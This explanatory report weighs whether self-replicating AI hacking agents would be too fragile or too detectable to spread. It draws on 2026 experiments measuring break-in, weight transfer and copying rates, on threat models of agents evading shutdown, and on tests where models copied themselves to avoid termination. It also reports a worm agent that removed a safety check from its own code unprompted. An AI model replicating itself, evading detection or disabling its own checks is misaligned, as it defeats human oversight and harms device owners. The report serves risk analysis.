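# Would self-replicating cyber agents be too fragile or too detectable to succeed?

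## Self-replicating cyber agents and the two objections to them

A self-replicating cyber agent is an AI system that breaks into a computer and installs a working copy of itself, which then does the same to other computers. Programs that spread by copying themselves date from the last century, but now a language model, the type of AI system behind chatbots, could potentially plan and carry out the break-in and set up its own copy without human help. Some AI researchers and company heads warn that such agents could spread until nobody could stop them, and could then do catastrophic harm. Many security practitioners doubt this because they expect the agents to break down in real networks and expect defenders to notice them.

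The dispute intensified in 2026. In May, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov et al., 2026), a paper from the Berkeley AI safety group Palisade Research, described agents that hacked deliberately weak test machines and set up working copies of themselves there. Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist, said at the time that as far as he knew nobody had done this outside a laboratory with a locally run model (Futurism, *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*). In October, Zhou and Freeman, two researchers at the AI company Anthropic, argued in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (2026) that small models might be months away from copying themselves across cheap household devices.

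### The parts of an agent

Training a language model produces its weights, a file of numbers that ranges from less than a gigabyte for the smallest models to more than a terabyte for the largest. Running the model is called inference, and for capable models it takes one or more graphics processors (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once. A model by itself only turns text into more text. It becomes an agent when software called a harness runs the commands it writes on a computer and feeds the results back to it, repeating this until the task ends.

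Copying an agent therefore means copying its weights, its harness and its prompt, the text that sets the task. The harness and the prompt are small, but the weights are large. The largest model that Air and colleagues tested as a self-copier had about 119 gigabytes of weights. It was an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer's servers. An agent built on such a model can send the weights to the new machine or, as Zhou and Freeman point out, download them again from a public site. Developers keep the weights of commercial models such as Claude and GPT on their own servers, so an agent running on one of those would have to steal the weights first or install another model in its place.

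A copy can also work without its own model. This kind of copy, called a dependent copy, has only the harness and the prompt, and queries a model running elsewhere. It can run on almost any machine, but it stops working if whoever runs that model refuses its queries. A model-hosting copy runs its model on the machine it occupies, which requires powerful hardware, but no outside supplier can cut it off.

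### Worms, botnets and self-spreading prompts

A worm is a program that spreads by copying itself from one machine to another without human help. A botnet is a large set of hijacked devices that an attacker controls, and worms are one way to build one. 字母榜's *阿莫迪所说的“僵尸网络”到底有多恐怖？* (2026), a Chinese technology column, gives two examples of their scale. The malware Mirai infected more than 65,000 internet-connected devices on its first active day about ten years ago, and later peaked above 600,000. In March 2026, American, German and Canadian authorities acted against four botnets that together had infected more than three million devices, mostly cameras, video recorders and Wi-Fi routers. The botnets' operators rented the devices out and used them for hundreds of thousands of attacks, many of which flooded a website with more traffic than it could handle.

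An ordinary worm can use only the attacks its author wrote into it. Each attack exploits a weakness the author knew about, such as a flaw in a particular program or a factory password that owners never change. The worm fails on machines without that weakness, and it can no longer spread once owners have fixed the weakness everywhere. An agent can instead examine each machine, look for whatever weakness is there and work out how to exploit it. In one of the Palisade runs, the starting prompt contained no attack code, and each of the three target machines had a different flaw. The same flexibility helps after the break-in. A model with nine billion parameters (the individual numbers in the weights) got inference running on eight of the nine kinds of hardware that Zhou and Freeman tried.

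Antoine Casanova-Mazet, who works on AI adoption at a Swiss business school, called the result "a worm with a planner attached" in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*. The phrase is apt, but a conventional worm is a small program that can run on a camera, while an agent also needs a model. Much of the argument that such agents would fail rests on the model's size and hardware requirements.

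Self-spreading prompts, which news coverage also calls AI worms, are a different threat. In 2024 Cohen, Bitton and Nassi built a text that passed between AI applications, such as assistants that look up stored documents and add them to the model's input. An assistant that reads the text follows its instructions and passes it on. This process doesn't take over a machine or move a model. The text depends at every step on applications run by other people, who can filter it or switch the application off. The two objections concern agents that take over computers, and the argument that such agents are too large to hide does not apply to a paragraph of text.

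### The claim that such agents could escape control

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, introduced a "rogue replication" threat model in 2024. As Air and colleagues summarise it, the threat model treats agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a separate class of threat. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built RepliBench, which tests four abilities that AISI says an agent would need to replicate in the wild: getting hold of the model's weights, obtaining money or computing power, installing the model on new machines, and staying on them for long periods. Hacking can help with more than one of these, since a hijacked server provides both computing power and a machine on which to run the model.

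Policy researchers have described a stronger kind of system under the name highly autonomous cyber-capable agents, or HACCAs. The definition sets a high bar. A HACCA can plan and carry out attacks on well-defended networks for weeks or months without human supervision, at a level at least equal to ten experienced hackers working for several months with up to a million dollars. To keep going it would rely on five tactics:

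- setting up and maintaining the machines and software it runs on
- coordinating its many copies
- acquiring computing power and money
- evading detection and shutdown
- adapting to defences and improving its own abilities

Most of this list describes the work of keeping an organisation running, rather than break-ins. Successful attacks on test servers, however many, cannot show that an agent would manage to keep an organisation running.

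Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the best-known public version of the claim in September 2026. He wrote that within six to twelve months a swarm of agents could be "capable of taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet", and that the damage might reach hundreds of billions of dollars, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic CEO warns of AI-driven botnet 'swarm' taking over the entire internet*. He gave few specifics about how this would happen. Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of new technology, described one path in Hürriyet Daily News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*. In his scenario, an agent arranges to run on hardware its developer does not control, so the developer can no longer switch it off, and then spreads by hacking more machines or finding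 money to pay for them.

People could release a self-replicating cyber agent on purpose, or an agent could start spreading on its own. Air and colleagues distinguish propensity (whether a system tries to replicate) from capability (whether it succeeds if it tries). Both objections are about capability, so if they are right, it matters little whether a person released the agent or it started spreading on its own.

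### The fragility objection

Spelled out, the argument that agents would break down runs as follows.

1. To replicate, an agent must complete a chain of steps: find a suitable machine, break in, bring over the weights, start the model and launch the copy.
2. Any step can fail, and a failed step ends the attempt.
3. Real networks differ from test networks in ways that make failure more likely.
4. Therefore copies do not manage to replace themselves, and the spread stops.

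Practitioners have mostly focused on the third premise. O'Reilly told the *Guardian* that Palisade's test environments were "like soft jelly in many cases" and that the outcome might look far less frightening in a company network with even moderate monitoring. In Qubit's Hungarian report *Sikerült megfigyelni, ahogy az AI biztonsági réseket kihasználva másolja le és többszörözi* (2026), Michał Woźniak, an independent security specialist, similarly said that the researchers had planted the weaknesses themselves, so he saw no present danger to secure company networks or banks. The Palisade team concedes much of this. Its targets had no intrusion detection or other defensive layers, and the prompt told the agent which machine to attack. The team said in The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves* that hardened defences would stop most attempts immediately.

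The variety of devices on the internet supports the same premise. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, argued in CBS News' *Could AI really take over the internet?* that the internet has millions of routers from different makers, running different operating systems, so an attacker has no single system to compromise. His argument is stronger against a worm with one fixed method than against an agent that can study an unfamiliar device, though each new type of device still gives the agent another chance to fail.

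Scarce hardware is another reason to expect failure, because a copy that hosts its own model needs a machine, or a group of machines, able to run it. John Thickstun of Cornell University told CBS News that advanced chips are in short supply and that AI would need human help to gain much more access to them. Air and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck for their own agents outside the laboratory is probably finding servers that have GPUs, are reachable and are weak enough to break into. Zhou and Freeman tried to show a way round that bottleneck using cheap devices. Fifteen inexpensive Android television boxes together ran a relatively large model, though slowly, according to Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns*.

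Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion does not yet follow, because the population can grow while most attempts fail. It grows if the reproduction number, the average number of new copies that one copy makes before defenders remove it, is above one. If each copy gets the same number of attempts, the reproduction number is that number multiplied by the per-attempt success rate. If one attempt in ten succeeds, a copy that gets five attempts before its removal leaves half a successor on average, and the population dies out. With fifteen attempts, a copy leaves one and a half successors on average, and the population grows. The fragility objection therefore needs an estimate of the reproduction number as well as a list of obstacles.

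### The detectability objection

The argument from detection starts where the agent has already got in.

1. A working copy leaves large traces: many gigabytes of transferred files, heavy GPU use and unusual network traffic.
2. Defenders can see such traces and will recognise them as hostile.
3. Defenders who recognise a copy will remove it, and will do so faster than new copies appear.
4. Therefore the agents are found and eliminated before they spread far.

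O'Reilly illustrated the first premise by asking his interviewer to think how much noise an intruder would make by sending 100 gigabytes through a company network for every newly hacked machine. He compared it to walking through a china shop swinging a ball and chain. Jeff Watkins, chief AI officer at the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, told Live Science that replicating a full language model is not like copying a small worm, and that the resources involved mean a system as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos could not feasibly do it at present. Air and colleagues accept that detection is possible in principle. They list large transfers, odd patterns of GPU use, newly started inference software and network scanning as signals defenders could look for.

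These points apply to copies that host their own model. A dependent copy moves no weights and uses no GPU on the machine it occupies, but it relies on a model running elsewhere, which exposes it in other ways. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, says in Sabin's *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (2026) that suppliers of commercial models can monitor what attackers do with them and cut them off, while attackers who turn to open models must pay for computing power. "Either way it's a clear leash we've never had on a botnet," he said. This control is weaker if the agent steals its computing power instead of buying it, which is the scenario Zhou and Freeman examine.

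The detectability objection is weakest in its step from detectable traces to removal. A trace that monitoring software could record leads to removal only if someone runs the software on that machine, reads its warnings, interprets them correctly, and has the authority and means to act. The owner of a television box will usually meet none of these conditions, though a bank may meet them all.

Both objections concern the reproduction number. Failures make each attempt less likely to succeed, and removals reduce the number of attempts a copy can make. But the objections apply most strongly to models of different sizes. A larger model makes fewer mistakes but is harder to transfer and host, while a smaller one is easier to transfer but fails more often. Zhou and Freeman found, for example, that models with thirty billion parameters or fewer could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes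 when combining them, while GLM-5.2, a stronger open-weight model, completed a simplified version of the whole task. A critic therefore cannot safely assume that an agent's model will be both as large as the strongest models and as error-prone as the smallest. The trade-off also becomes less severe over time. In the Palisade tests, a newer model with 27 billion parameters produced working copies more often than an older one with 122 billion.

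### Three meanings of success

Much of the public argument goes wrong because "succeed" can refer to very different outcomes.

In local spread, the agent copies itself to other machines inside one organisation's network. The defenders are a single team with authority over every machine, and they can disconnect the whole network in an emergency. O'Reilly's remark about 100 gigabytes is persuasive for an ordinary office network, but less so for a company that trains or runs AI models, where, as Air and colleagues note, large model transfers and inference servers are routine.

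Persistence means that a population of copies survives on the internet indefinitely, with new copies at least replacing those that defenders remove. The population can be small, and it never has to enter a well-defended network. An agent that failed against every bank and large company could still persist on badly maintained devices that their owners don't monitor. The diversity of the internet is therefore a weak argument against persistence, which requires only enough devices that the agent can infect. Speed also matters less. Zhou and Freeman expect a replicator on household devices to take days to double in number, but still think it would be hard to shut down because it has no central point to switch off.

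Agents could persist without reaching catastrophic scale, which means being able to do damage on the order that Amodei described or disable services such as electricity, water and payments. Ciaran Martin, the former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, made this objection to the October paper in Global News' *Rogue AI models could self-replicate in your smart ovens or TVs*, saying that running a small model on cheap televisions "does not a security crisis make". Conventional botnets partly support his objection, since the four that the authorities attacked in March held more than three million devices without causing a catastrophe. There would also be far fewer working agents than hijacked devices. Kimwolf, a botnet reported in 2025, contained more than 1.8 million Android devices. If every one matched the television boxes in Anthropic's test, and each running model needed fifteen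 of them, the whole botnet would support about 120,000 slow agents.

However, arguments against a total takeover of the internet do not rule out a catastrophe. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, told CBS News that an incident could be a disaster without involving the whole network. Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel told Sabin that agents would only have to compromise a handful of widely used software suppliers to have a global effect. In 2024, one faulty update from a security firm grounded flights and disrupted hospitals with no attacker involved. An agent that targeted such suppliers would need far fewer copies, but it would have to work inside companies that probably watch their systems much more closely than the owner of a television box does.

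## How an agent copies itself to another machine and where attempts fail

To copy itself, an agent has to find another machine, identify a weakness in it, gain access, transfer its software, start a model there or connect to one elsewhere, and launch the copy. If the fragility objection is right, most attempts will fail. In 2026, two research teams tested agents on most of these steps and counted the failures.

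Attempts tended to fail at different stages in the two studies. The agents in Palisade's tests usually broke in and then failed to get a model running. A worm from the University of Toronto had more trouble breaking in, but once inside it usually launched a copy. Most of this difference probably comes from the targets and the tools the researchers provided, so neither study's results give a general failure rate for AI agents.

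### The two experiments

Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, released a worm into an isolated network of 33 virtual machines that stood in for a company's servers, workstations and small connected devices, such as a printer and a camera. The worm chose its actions using an open-weight model from 2025, which the researchers did not retrain and which was small enough to run on one GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. They gave every machine at least one exploitable weakness and installed no defensive software. The worm started without a map of the network or a list of the machines' weaknesses, although the researchers supplied an ordinary user's login for three of the machines. Each of the 15 runs started with a single copy of the worm and lasted seven days without intervention.

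In an average run, the worm identified 31.3 weaknesses, gained administrator rights on 23.1 of the 33 machines and launched copies on 20.4. The paper describes the 23.1 machines as 73.8% of the network, but they are 70% of it, and 73.8% is the share of identified weaknesses that the worm exploited. The worm took about five days to reach half the network because it queried its model hundreds of times for each target.

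The worm could edit its own code, so its logs were not reliable evidence of what it had done. The researchers therefore also logged in to every machine after each run to look for running copies and other signs of a break-in.

The Palisade team ran more than a thousand shorter tests. In each one, an agent attacked a single machine running a small web application with one flaw. Air and colleagues used four common kinds of flaw:

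- a login system that would generate a valid credential for any user (hash bypass)
- a support form that executed text typed into it (template injection)
- a search box that passed commands to the database (SQL injection)
- a dashboard that accepted forged session cookies (broken access control)

A run counted as a success when the model on the new machine answered queries. The team separately scored whether the new copy could attack another machine.

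### Finding a machine and its weakness

Neither experiment properly tested whether an agent can find suitable machines. Palisade's prompt named the target. The Toronto worm had to scan for machines, but on a network where every machine was vulnerable and reachable from every other. Guan and colleagues call this density artificial, since a real network would mix vulnerable machines with hardened ones. On a mixed network, an agent would spend part of its time on machines it could not enter, and neither experiment shows how much.

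The Toronto worm correctly identified the target's weakness in 82% of attempts. The rate was about the same for documented software flaws (80.3%) as for general weaknesses such as poor configuration (82.6%). The worm could find a documented flaw by matching a program's version number against a database, but to find a general weakness it had to combine several clues about how that particular machine was set up. When it failed, it had usually identified a nonexistent weakness, or focused on an ordinary service and overlooked the vulnerable one. The rate was lowest for web applications (73.5%) because the model had trouble navigating complicated pages.

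Some of the smaller models failed at this stage even on Palisade's simpler targets. The models found the web application in nearly every run, but Qwen3.6-27B, which has 27 billion parameters, extracted login details from it in only 28 of 48 runs. Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.5, both from Anthropic, did so in every run.

### Gaining access

Breaking in was the main obstacle in the Toronto network. Guan and colleagues report that 44% of attempts gained administrator rights. Where the worm had identified the weakness, the rate was 52% for documented flaws and 55% for general ones. Malformed code caused 66% of the failures at this stage. In these cases, the worm found the right weakness and picked a suitable technique, but then misplaced a quotation mark, chose the wrong setting for a tool or failed to carry the result of one stage into the next. In another 25% of failures, it identified the kind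 of weakness but could not find the exact location of the flaw.

The 44% figure may be too high. The paper's own counts for each machine add up to 337 successes in 996 attempts, or 34%. The researchers averaged some of their rates over machines rather than attempts, which gives more weight to easy targets and could explain part of the gap.

Both averages hide large differences between machines. The worm compromised one web server in all 15 attempts. On another, which had the flaw that attackers used in the 2017 breach of the credit agency Equifax, it gained administrator rights in one of 54 attempts. A small model can therefore fail to exploit a weakness that human attackers have used for years. The worm still compromised 70% of the network, even though most of its attempts failed, because several copies could try the same machine.

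Three of the machines had flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training ended. The worm could look up published information about them while it ran, and it gained administrator rights in 41 of 67 attempts. One document of public instructions was enough for two of the flaws. The worm did not discover these flaws, but the result shows that it could use attacks its model had not learned in training.

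Success also depended on what the worm happened to find. In one run, which they excluded from the results, the researchers accidentally packaged a file of the network's administrator passwords with the worm's code. The worm found the passwords, shared them among its copies, and then spread much faster.

Palisade's targets made this step much easier. Each application stored a login for the machine it ran on, and that account could act as administrator without another password. Of the runs in which an agent logged in to the first target, only two failed to gain administrator rights. Air and colleagues acknowledge that real web applications rarely expose such logins, and that an attacker would typically need further steps to reach the operating system. Palisade's break-in rates are therefore weak evidence about ordinary servers, but its results are more informative about the steps that follow.

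### Transferring the software and starting a model

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), a technical report, defines self-replication strictly, requiring the agent to deploy a complete working replica, including its model weights, application code and software environment. Many of the copies in the two experiments do not meet this definition.

The Toronto worm did not copy model weights in its main runs. The team had 30 GPUs for 15 simultaneous networks, so every copy used a shared pool of GPUs outside those networks. The worm transferred its code to the new machine, installed the software it needed and launched a copy that sent its model queries to the pool. It succeeded on 88% of the machines where it had gained sufficient access. Each run produced an average of 20.4 copies, all of which depended on the pool.

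The shared pool limits what we can conclude from the main runs. Guan and colleagues argue that their design has no single point of failure, because copies can switch to another GPU machine if one goes down. But in the main runs every query travelled back through the chain of copies to the machine where the worm had started, and the runs did not test whether the population would survive losing that machine. The pool also gave the worm more computing power at the start than a single hijacked GPU would have, which makes its early spread look faster. But new copies added no computing power, which may be why the number of infected machines at first grew at a constant rate instead of accelerating.

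The team tested model installation separately on the five machines meant to have GPUs. The agent started with administrator access and had to install the worm, start a local model and launch a copy that used it. It succeeded in 68.8% of 32 attempts, compared with 93.8% on the same machines when the copy did not use a local model. The extra failures came from missing software, wrong settings for the program that runs the model, and new copies that could not connect to it. If installation success does not depend on how the worm got in, one attempt has about a 30% chance (44% × 68.8%) of producing a copy that hosts a model.

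If installation failed, the agent could still launch a dependent copy. Dependent copies let the population grow as long as enough machines elsewhere run the model.

Palisade required a working model on every target. Its Qwen agents, which run on Alibaba's open-weight models, copied their own weights. The Claude and GPT agents had no access to theirs, so they installed Qwen3.5-122B, a 122-billion-parameter model that the researchers had placed on the starting machine. The table shows Air and colleagues' results for the first target and excludes runs in which the model refused the task.

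| Model running the agent | Weights copied | Runs | Gained administrator rights | Produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | its own | 25 | 9 (36%) | 0 (0%) |
| Qwen3.6-35B | its own | 31 | 25 (81%) | 4 (13%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | its own | 47 | 30 (64%) | 9 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | its own | 48 | 28 (58%) | 16 (33%) |
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 | 36 (100%) | 2 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen3.5-122B | 37 | 37 (100%) | 6 (16%) |
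| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 | 35 (97%) | 29 (81%) |
| GPT-5 | Qwen3.5-122B | 47 | 45 (96%) | 0 (0%) |
| GPT-5.1 | Qwen3.5-122B | 85 | 77 (91%) | 0 (0%) |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 | 34 (94%) | 12 (33%) |

The samples are small, so the difference between 13% and 19% means little. The gap between the last two columns is much larger. GPT-5.1 broke in 77 times, transferred the weights 22 times, started the program that serves the model once and never got a response from it. Claude Opus 4.5 started that program 26 times, but the copy responded in only six runs. Qwen3.5-122B handed the copying to a second agent after the break-in and lost half of its successful break-ins at the handover. Air and colleagues attribute most failures after the handover to transfers that timed out or to the second agent running out of context, the limited amount of text a model can process at once. Better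 software around the model could reduce both problems.

Leaving out refusals makes sense in a test of capability, but it raises the measured success rate considerably. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 77 of 124 runs and produced a working copy in 7% of all runs, counting refusals. Refusals offer little protection against a person who deliberately releases an agent, because further training can remove them from an open-weight model.

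Claude Opus 4.6's 81% success rate is for installing a weaker model, Qwen, on a soft target. The resulting Qwen agents succeeded in only 19% of runs against that same target. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports that Opus produced 13,000 copies in twelve hours in a public simulator, which Palisade built by chaining together the measured success rates and times. The simulator assumes an unlimited supply of targets, and the researchers describe its output as an upper limit. Growth that fast also requires every generation to perform about as well as Opus. Qwen agents average about 50 minutes per hop, which allows roughly fourteen rounds in twelve hours. If each copy succeeded 19% of the time in each round, one copy would become about eleven.

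### Launching the copy and repeating the process

A copy adds to the spread only if it can make further copies. In the Toronto runs, the chain from the first copy to the last averaged about five generations and reached seven at most.

In the first of two tests of repeated copying, Air and colleagues saved a hijacked machine as an agent had left it, then restarted it as the attacker against a new target. Qwen3.5-122B produced a working copy in 19% of runs at the first hop, 9% at the second and 6% at the third. Differences in the applications at each hop, or in how each agent had set up its machine, could explain the decline. It does not mean that copies get worse with each hop, since copying a file of weights does not degrade it, and agents gained administrator rights more often at the later hops than at the first.

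The team then ran an uninterrupted chain across rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. Qwen3.6-27B broke into one machine after another, each time transferring its weights and harness and starting a new agent with the original prompt. Three hops took 2 hours and 41 minutes. The researchers had configured each machine so that the same name always led to the next target, so no copy had to search for one. One chain also doesn't show how often chains succeed. In a related test, each new copy had to start the next attack without help from the researchers' software. Two of 32 runs with Qwen3.5-122B and one of 16 with Qwen3.6-35B produced a working copy.

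Agents can sometimes repair a failed launch. Some of the Toronto worm's copies shut down at startup because a safety check mistakenly registered them as running outside the laboratory. Several times, the parent agent read the error message, found the check in the code, removed it and launched the copy successfully, without being told to. The check only guarded against accidental launches, and the barriers that contained the worm were out of its reach. This matters for the fragility objection because an error that would stop a conventional worm may only delay an agent.

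### Tests before and after these experiments

Before 2026, evaluators mostly tested the steps separately. In April 2025, AISI's *RepliBench* divided replication into 20 families of tasks, such as renting a server or moving weights past security measures, and simulated outside services where possible. The best of the seven leading models tested had more than a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries on 15 of the 20 families, and on the hardest versions of nine. The models did well at renting computers and handling cryptocurrency, but struggled to get past identity checks, defeat realistic protections on weights, and set up copies that would keep running.

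AISI designed the benchmark to show when a model cannot replicate. A model that fails some of the necessary tasks probably cannot replicate, but success on all of them would not prove that it can carry out the whole sequence. Which tasks are necessary also depends on the route an agent takes. An agent that hijacks servers needs no bank account, and one built on an open-weight model doesn't need to steal its weights. Failing an identity check is therefore weak evidence that the kind of agent Guan and colleagues built could not replicate.

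According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of the 20 evaluations, and by summer 2025 two models had passed 60%. The report cautions that the tasks are simplified versions of real actions and that models were unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions at the time. Models did best at obtaining money and computing power, and worst at installing themselves on new machines and keeping access to them. Similarly, the older models Palisade tested often broke into machines but rarely produced working copies. Claude Opus 4.6 largely closed the gap between break-ins and working copies on Palisade's targets, which suggests that at least the installation problem was temporary.

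Other tests examined whether agents would choose to replicate. In a March 2025 study, Xudong Pan of Fudan University and his colleagues tested 32 models and found that 11 copied themselves when given prompts such as "prevent yourself from being killed", according to Wired's *AI Worms and Viruses Are Coming* (2026). In the scenario that *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* added in February 2026, an agent also faces a threat of termination, because an automated process periodically shuts services down while the agent balances the load on a set of model servers. Such tests are better evidence of whether agents tend to replicate than of whether they could break into machines that their owners had tried to secure.

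GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the most recent test, a simplified one in Zhou and Freeman's October experiments. Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) notes that the researchers had removed some of the security steps. No one has demonstrated replication against targets that resist at every step.

### What people built for the agents

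The Toronto results depend heavily on the researchers' harness. In long attacks, small models tend to lose track of passwords they have already found, repeat attacks that have failed, and try to gain administrator rights on machines they have not yet entered. The harness compensates by dividing the attack into stages, showing the model only the information relevant to the current stage, checking each plan against earlier failures, and supplying technical facts that a small model lacks. Guan and colleagues argue that earlier evaluations underrated small models because the models failed for lack of information rather than lack of reasoning ability.

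The 88% replication rate also reflects a lot of human work. The model kept making syntax errors when it had to set up its own software on new machines, so the researchers wrote tools that package the worm's code, install the other software it needs and start the copy. The model still takes over when a tool fails, for example because a machine denies permission or has an unusual configuration.

It is unclear how much the harness helped, because the paper gives no success rate for the same model without it. Other work suggests the effect can be considerable. AISI spent two weeks improving the harness of one leading model, and its score on a set of hacking tasks rose by nearly ten percentage points. The improved harness also reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the text the ordinary one needed. Guan and colleagues cite Incalmo, a system for attacking networks of several machines, which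 succeeded in 37 of 40 test environments after its developers reorganised it around the stages of an attack.

Much of what the Toronto team had to build for a small model may become unnecessary as models improve. The Palisade team used general-purpose harnesses that it had not tuned for the task. Its harness for Claude gave the model little more than a command line. With that harness, the success rate rose from 16% for Opus 4.5 to 81% for Opus 4.6, released about three months later.

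An agent can fail less often than the model it runs on. Someone who releases a worm on purpose can fix common failures once, in the harness, and every later copy inherits the fix. Critics who call these agents fragile because a small model makes mistakes when working alone are therefore likely to overestimate how often a well-built worm would fail.

An agent that began to replicate on its own would not start with this advantage. It would have to write or find comparable tools, or manage without them, and the Toronto experiment does not show that it could. Palisade's tests come closer to this case, but the prompt still set out the main steps. Whether someone released the agent on purpose therefore affects its chances of success as well as its motives.

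The Toronto rates might also be lower on an unfamiliar network. The same team wrote the harness and built the test network, and it added several safeguards to the harness after watching the worm fail during development. Such safeguards work best under conditions their developers have seen. The model can handle some problems the developers did not foresee. For example, software downloads failed on one machine because it did not recognise the laboratory's security certificate. The worm worked out the cause, downloaded what it needed another way and finished the installation.

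## Whether small errors add up to failure

An agent can be reliable at each step and still fail at most of what it attempts. Suppose it gets each step right with probability p, the steps are independent, and one mistake ends the attempt. It then completes n steps with probability pⁿ. An agent that gets 95% of its steps right would complete a 50-step attempt only about 8% of the time (0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.077), and a 100-step attempt less than 1% of the time. The argument is powerful because it applies even on an unguarded network, where the agent should still fail if the attempt takes enough steps.

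But the result is very sensitive to the error rate. Halving the rate from 5% to 2.5% raises success over 50 steps from 8% to 28%, and a rate of 1% raises it to about 60%. The result also assumes that every mistake is fatal, which fits poorly with the Toronto worm's success rate of 34%. If each of the worm's attacks took 300 model queries and every answer had to be right, the model would have to be right 99.6% of the time to succeed that often. The model often misplaced quotation marks and invented web pages, so it was almost certainly less accurate than that, and most of its mistakes must have been recoverable.

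### Correcting mistakes and trying again

An agent reads the result of each command before choosing the next, so it can notice and fix many of its mistakes. If it repairs four out of five, a 5% error rate per step leaves a fatal mistake in only 1% of steps, and the chance of completing 50 steps without a fatal mistake rises from 8% to about 60%. The software that runs the agent, called a harness, can also help. Guan and colleagues' harness confirms that the agent has the access it believes it has before letting it move to the next stage, and makes it drop its current theory about the target's weakness after several steps without progress.

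Such checks work best on mistakes that produce an error message or a failed login. If the agent is wrong about the target, it may see neither, and it can waste a whole attempt on a weakness that isn't there.

If the attempt fails anyway, the agent can start again. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability q, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ. The agent with the 8% success rate would have about a 55% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. The best of Palisade's self-copying models produced a working copy in 33% of attempts, and at that rate five attempts would give about an 86% chance.

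Retries can therefore offset much of the effect of compounding errors, but only if the attempts are reasonably independent and a failed attempt leaves the agent able to try again.

### Whether copies fail on the same machines

The copies' errors are probably not independent, because the copies share one model. If that model handles a certain kind of web application poorly, ten copies may all fail on it.

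Tests outside hacking show this pattern. METR has run many models several times on the same tasks. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites a finding by Nguyen and Fithian that all runs of a task agreed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. A model tends to solve a given task every time or not at all, so a second try helps less than the retry formula implies.

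In the Toronto results, the worm had taken 70% of the machines after a week, which is about what independent attempts would produce. It made 996 attempts over 15 runs of 33 machines, or about two per machine in each run. At the reported success rate of 44% per attempt, two independent tries would take 69% of the machines. The result is below the 94% expected from five independent tries because the worm made fewer tries per machine.

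That match is partly luck. The worm stopped attacking a machine once it had taken it over, so it tried the easiest machine once per run and the hardest about four times. Because of this imbalance, the true success rate was probably closer to 34%. We therefore can't tell from the network-wide total whether failures were correlated.

Failures clearly clustered by machine. If every attempt had the same 34% chance, about 18 of the 54 attempts on the web server with the Equifax flaw should have succeeded, but only one did. The four hardest machines accounted for 222 attempts, more than a fifth of the total, but only ten successes. The success rate on the other machines was 42%.

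Clustering of this kind can make retries much less useful. Suppose an agent succeeds 80% of the time on half the machines and 8% on the other half. Its average success rate is 44%, but five tries per machine would take only 67% of the network, compared with 94% if every machine were equally difficult.

A blind spot in the model is only one possible cause. Several others could have contributed:

- Some machines may be difficult for any attacker.
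- The worm could enter some machines only with a password stored on another machine, so any attempt before it found the password was likely to fail.
- Earlier attempts had probably left some services unresponsive, so later ones failed even with a correct attack.
- The runs ended after seven days, which left little time for retries on the hardest machines.

A setup error also made one machine impossible to exploit in ten of the 15 runs, which slightly lowers the network-wide total. Running different models against the same machines would help separate difficult targets from blind spots, which a different model might get past.

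Guan and colleagues argue that copies make up for one another's failures. The counts support this for most of the network but not for the hardest machines. At one success in 54 attempts, the worm would need about 37 tries for an even chance against the Equifax server, or roughly ten weeks at the observed pace. (An estimate based on a single success is very rough.)

Correlated failure limits how much of a local network an agent can take over. It is less of an obstacle to persistence on the internet, where a copy can give up on a difficult machine and try another. Correlation doesn't change the average number of successes, which is the number of tries multiplied by the average success rate, but it does make the outcome more variable. Some copies will land among easy machines and multiply, while others leave no successors, so a small population is more likely to die out early. A defence that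 exploits a blind spot shared by every copy would also stop them all at once.

### Time horizons and the half-life model

The best data on how AI agents fail as tasks get longer come from METR, which times people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then tests models on the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is how long people take on tasks that the model completes half the time. Its 80% horizon is shorter because the model has to succeed 80% of the time.

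Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that the early results fitted a simple model in which an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task. Its success rate on a task of length t is then 0.5^(t/h), where h is the 50% horizon, which acts like a radioactive half-life. This is the compounding argument with human minutes in place of steps. Doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

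The rule also predicts that an agent's 80% horizon, the length of task it completes 80% of the time, should be about a third of its 50% horizon, and its 99% horizon about one seventieth. METR had measured 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the leading model, a ratio of one quarter. Ord took the good fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. Both conclusions would support the fragility objection, but he cautioned that nobody knew whether the rule held for other kinds of task.

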